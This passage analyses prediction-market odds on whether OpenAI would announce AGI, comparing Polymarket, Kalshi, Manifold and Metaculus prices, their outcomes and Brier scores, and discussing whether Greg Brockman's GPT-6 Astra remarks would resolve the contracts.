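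Few people could trade on both Polymarket and Kalshi to close the three-point gap between them, because Polymarket had barred US residents since its 2022 settlement with the CFTC, while Kalshi was then an exchange for US residents. Even those with access to both had little reason to close it. They could have bought Yes on Kalshi for 24 cents and No on Polymarket for 73 cents, spending 97 cents to collect $1 whether or not OpenAI announced AGI. The profit would have been about 3% over eleven months before fees, less than US Treasury bills paid, and both bets could have lost if the two sites judged an ambiguous statement differently.

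The level of the prices is harder to justify. Someone who was sure that OpenAI wouldn't announce AGI could buy No on Polymarket at 73 cents and make 37% by the end of the year. With a return that large, the cost of tying up money can't explain a Yes price of 27 cents. It can explain a price of one or two cents, because almost nobody wants to lock up 98 cents for months to earn two. Near the end, one Polymarket trader sold about 1,750 No shares at 99.9 cents, giving up $1.75 to get the money back at once, according to Struct.

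### The last months of 2025

Metaculus is a forecasting site where people compete for accuracy scores and don't stake money. Its question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2024), written by RyanBeck, covered every major laboratory, so its probability should have been at least as high as that of a claim by OpenAI alone. In October 2025, the 355 forecasters put it at 5%, with a range of 2% to 10%. By late November, the question had 371 forecasters and the community estimate was 1%.

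These estimates are far below the "hint at" market's 19% in July, but they came after GPT-5, which Altman had said was not AGI. The shorter time left also accounts for much of the difference. If the weekly chance stayed the same, 19% in July would fall to about 9% by mid-October. A same-day comparison would be needed to show that Metaculus forecasters were more sceptical than Manifold's traders. In December, weeks before the 2025 deadline, The Information found that real-money traders on Kalshi and Polymarket still saw an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026.

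## How did the markets resolve, and how good were the odds?

Every market with a confirmed outcome resolved No. Kalshi's contracts on an OpenAI announcement resolved No on 1 January 2025 and again on 1 January 2026, according to Octagon AI, a site that publishes machine-written analyses of Kalshi's contracts. Much of its analysis is unreliable. For example, it opens with the claim that traders expect OpenAI to achieve AGI before 2026, a deadline that had already passed. But the site lists the outcomes separately, by contract code, and they look like data taken directly from the exchange.

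| Question | Outcome | Date | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, announcement in 2024 | No | 31 December 2024 | $907,000 | Polymarket |
| Kalshi, announcement in 2024 | No | 1 January 2025 | Not given | Octagon AI |
| Manifold, GPT-5 called AGI on release | NO | 8 August 2025 | Ṁ639, 16 traders | Manifold |
| Kalshi, announcement in 2025 | No | 1 January 2026 | Not given | Octagon AI |
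| Metaculus, any major lab, tournament version | No | Not given | 107 forecasters | Metaculus |
| Metaculus, any major lab, main version | Unconfirmed (1% in November 2025) | Due 1 January 2026 | 371 forecasters | Metaculus |
| Polymarket, announcement in 2025 | Unconfirmed (last trades at 0.1 cents for Yes) | Due 31 December 2025 | $358,000, 1,000 traders | Struct |
| Manifold, "hint at" | Unconfirmed (19% in July 2025) | Due end of 2025 | Ṁ1 million, 1,800 traders | Manifold |
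| Manifold, Roose's question | Unconfirmed | Due end of 2025 | Not given | None |

Metaculus ran its question twice under the same title. The version with a confirmed outcome was part of a tournament for AI forecasting systems, so most of its 107 forecasters were probably bots.

The two unconfirmed Manifold outcomes matter most because those questions had the loosest rules. It is also unconfirmed who decided them and whether anyone objected. Altman said "okay, fine, we built AGIs" two weeks before both deadlines, and a trader holding YES would have had good reason to cite it. A No on Kalshi doesn't show how Manifold's moderators, or the creator of Roose's question, treated that remark.

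### Scoring the odds

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table gives scores for the two real-money prices from early February 2025 and for a forecast of 1%, which one Manifold trader expected somebody to argue for.

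| Forecast | Score if No | Score if Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (Polymarket) | 0.073 | 0.533 |
| 24% (Kalshi) | 0.058 | 0.578 |
| 1% (base rate) | 0.0001 | 0.980 |

The 1% forecast scores far better on a No, but this doesn't show that 1% was the real chance. When an event doesn't happen, the lowest forecast always scores best, however likely the event was. Suppose the true chance of an announcement was 27%. A forecaster who said 1% would still get the better score 73% of the time, but would have a worse average over many such events (0.265, against 0.197 for a forecaster who said 27%) because the score penalizes the rare misses so heavily.

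One No is therefore weak evidence about which forecast was right. It had a 73% chance of happening if the true chance of a Yes was 27%, and a 99% chance if the true chance was 1%. Somebody who started out evenly split between those two forecasts should move only to about 58% in favour of the 1% forecast after seeing the No. Ten Nos on unrelated contracts priced at 27% would be much stronger evidence that the prices were too high, because if 27% were correct for each contract, there would be only a 4% chance of all ten resolving No.

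The table of outcomes has five confirmed Nos, but they amount to far fewer than five separate tests. If Altman had announced AGI at the launch of GPT-5, that one statement would probably have resolved the 2025 questions on Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus to Yes. The 2024 and 2025 deadlines are closer to two separate tests, although traders who overestimated OpenAI's willingness to make an announcement in 2024 could easily have made the same mistake in 2025.

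Timing also affects the scores. The Metaculus forecasters who said 1% in late November 2025 had about six weeks left, while Polymarket's traders in February had eleven months. A forecasting site can stop people from gaining by waiting if it scores everyone's forecast as it stood at one early moment. For its main question, Metaculus chose 25 December 2024, five days after the question opened. A fair comparison with Polymarket would use the Metaculus estimate from around that date.

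Manifold's GPT-5 question had a price of 9% in July 2025 and resolved NO, for a score of 0.008. That score is good, but there was very little betting, and the most successful trader made Ṁ15.

### Was 1% a better estimate?

It is better to judge the February prices by what traders had reason to believe at the time. The base-rate argument for 1% is that no company had ever announced AGI, but the estimate depends heavily on which cases are counted. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of something that has never happened in n attempts as 1/(n + 2). OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so by the start of 2025 it had gone nine full years without announcing AGI, which gives 1 in 11, or 9%. Counting only 2023 and 2024, the full years after ChatGPT's release, gives 1 in 4, or 25%. An estimate of 1% requires counting about a hundred company-years, most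 of them from companies whose announcement of AGI nobody would have believed.

Laplace's rule is crude, and two years is a very small sample. But a person could use the rule to get from the record alone to Polymarket's price without making an obvious mistake.

The other reply to the 1% argument was that OpenAI was unusual, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, kept saying that AGI was near and its contract with Microsoft gave a declaration commercial value. Both points are sound and justify a price well above 1%. But about two weeks before the February prices, Altman also wrote of AGI, "nor have we built it", and the contract gave Microsoft a strong reason to fight a premature declaration. A price of 5% to 10% would have been easier to defend than either 1% or 27%.

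### Why might the prices have been too high?

Some of the price could have come from traders hoping for a generous ruling, which Polymarket's contracts left room for. The current contract has the same wording as the 2025 version apart from the date. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives it a grade of C because it relies on multiple sources with no rule for breaking a tie. Polymarket settles outcomes through UMA's Optimistic Oracle, where a proposed outcome stands unless someone disputes it. Disputed cases can go to a vote by holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token.

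The prices give little support to the idea that traders were counting on a loose ruling. Kalshi relied on OpenAI alone as its source, and its price was only three points below Polymarket's. The "hint at" market had much vaguer rules than either, yet it stood at 22% in late February. If hopes of a loose ruling had raised prices much, that market should have been clearly the most expensive of the three.

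OpenAI's motive to announce is harder to test, but the contracts for 2026 offer a rough check. In late February 2026, Kalshi's price for an announcement before 2027 was 16%, according to Octagon AI. OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause in April. By early June, Polymarket's price for the same event was 12%, according to ClearMarket. If traders thought an announcement equally likely in every remaining week, the passage of time alone would have lowered the price from 16% to about 11%. The prices therefore don't suggest that losing the clause lowered the odds. However, they come from different sites, and the loss of the clause may have had opposing effects that cancelled out, because OpenAI lost a bargaining tool but became free to use the term "AGI" without starting a contract dispute.

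Thin trading makes prices erratic, and it can allow a few determined buyers to keep a price high. On the 2024 contract, the five accounts with the largest losses had all backed Yes and lost about $92,000 between them, roughly a tenth of the contract's total volume, according to a breakdown of the trades on Polymarket. One trader lost an entire $31,000 stake. The most successful No trader made $47,000. Another made a profit of about $8,000 on nine No trades worth about $8,000 in total, seemingly all within a day. If those figures are right, No must have been on sale for about 50 cents at some point, and nothing OpenAI said in 2024 easily explains that price.

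Gamblers also tend to overpay for long shots, a pattern that economists have studied mainly at racetracks. Traces of it appear at the very end of the 2025 contract. Of the last 25 trades that Struct lists, 19 were purchases of Yes at 0.1 cents, each costing less than ten cents in total. One buyer paid seven cents for a chance at $75. But a winning bet at February's price of 27 cents would have paid less than four times the stake, so a taste for long shots probably explains little of that price.

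The 37% return on No was far too large for tied-up money alone to explain, but tied-up money matters more when combined with risk. A hypothetical trader who thinks the chance of an announcement is 12% would value a No share at 88 cents, so she would expect to make about 20% by buying at 73 cents. She might reasonably require that return, since she would lose her whole stake if she were wrong and might struggle to sell early in a small market. She would then pay no more than 73 cents for No, leaving the Yes price at 27%, more than double her own estimate.

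That still requires someone to buy Yes at 27 cents, and the people drawn to these markets may have been unusually optimistic about AI. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on the forum LessWrong, found that the predictions it evaluated for 2025 mostly overestimated AI's progress. The review notes a selection effect, since people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. One such person, Victor Taelin, had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, meaning an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The review marked his prediction false. Its predictions are a convenience sample, and at least one underestimated progress, so the review can't show how large the bias was among traders. Still, the combination of optimistic buyers and sceptics who wanted a large return before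 betting against them explains the February prices better than any of the other causes alone.

### Contracts for 2026 and later

Traders were less confident of a declaration in 2026 than they had been of one in 2025. The Information reported odds of 11% to 15% in December, about half the level of the previous February, even though the new contracts had slightly longer to run. OpenAI had released GPT-5 without claiming AGI, and an expert panel would now have to review any declaration, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the panel requirement from disappointment.

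In April 2026 Solflare listed Kalshi's prices as 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These prices imply a nearly constant risk, so traders evidently had no particular model or date in mind. If 2026 passed without an announcement, the chance of one in 2027 would be 11 divided by 85, or 13%, and the chance over the following two years would also be about 13% a year.

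Kalshi's long-range price of 44% looks high beside forecasts of AGI itself. Metaculus showed two relevant forecasts after its 2025 question resolved. About 1,900 forecasters gave December 2032 as their central estimate for the arrival of AGI, and a much smaller group gave OpenAI a 21.6% chance of developing it first, behind Alphabet and Anthropic. Going by those figures, OpenAI's chance of developing AGI first and before 2030 appears to be below about 11%. Most of the 44% would then have to come from OpenAI claiming AGI before Metaculus forecasters would agree that it existed, or after a rival had built it. Some of the gap may reflect different definitions, since Kalshi's contract leaves the meaning of AGI to OpenAI.

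An undated listing by Solflare showed much higher prices for Kalshi's contract on any company, at 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. These prices imply a 19% chance of an announcement in 2029 if there has been none before then, but only a 7% chance in 2030 if there has still been none. It is hard to think of a reason for such a drop, and very few traders may have set the later prices.

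Polymarket's contract for an announcement by the end of 2026 attracted far less money than its predecessors. By June it had 504 traders and $78,000 in volume, according to Struct, and Yes shares were selling for 11.5 to 13 cents. The largest trade in the latest six days was worth $104. With bets that small, the price could easily be several points off without anyone finding it worthwhile to correct.

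### Did Brockman's remarks count?

The June prices predate the statement most likely to trigger these contracts, which Greg Brockman made at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. When reporters asked whether Astra could mark its arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model." Fried reports that he left users to decide whether the model met the definition.

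Polymarket's wording gives Yes holders their best case. The contract accepts an announcement by "an official representative of the company", and Brockman, OpenAI's president, was speaking at an official briefing. Fried's headline also attributed "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI itself, which helps if the outcome depends on credible reporting. But when a reporter asked Brockman directly whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he didn't say yes. According to the press account quoted by Siegler, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger. He had earlier called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and he worded his claim very cautiously, saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". The better reading is No, because Brockman avoided announcing AGI even when asked directly.

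The argument for Yes is weaker on Kalshi. Its OpenAI contract requires an announcement from the company, but Brockman presented the belief as his own. Under the any-company contract, a statement using the word "reached" could count, but only if it was official, explicit and made after the contract opened.

Siegler answered "yes-ish" to whether AGI had arrived and called Brockman's remarks a "declaration". He argues that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI now has nothing to lose by using it. If he is right, OpenAI may make such remarks more often, and traders will need to check more carefully whether a contract requires a formal announcement or only an executive's word.
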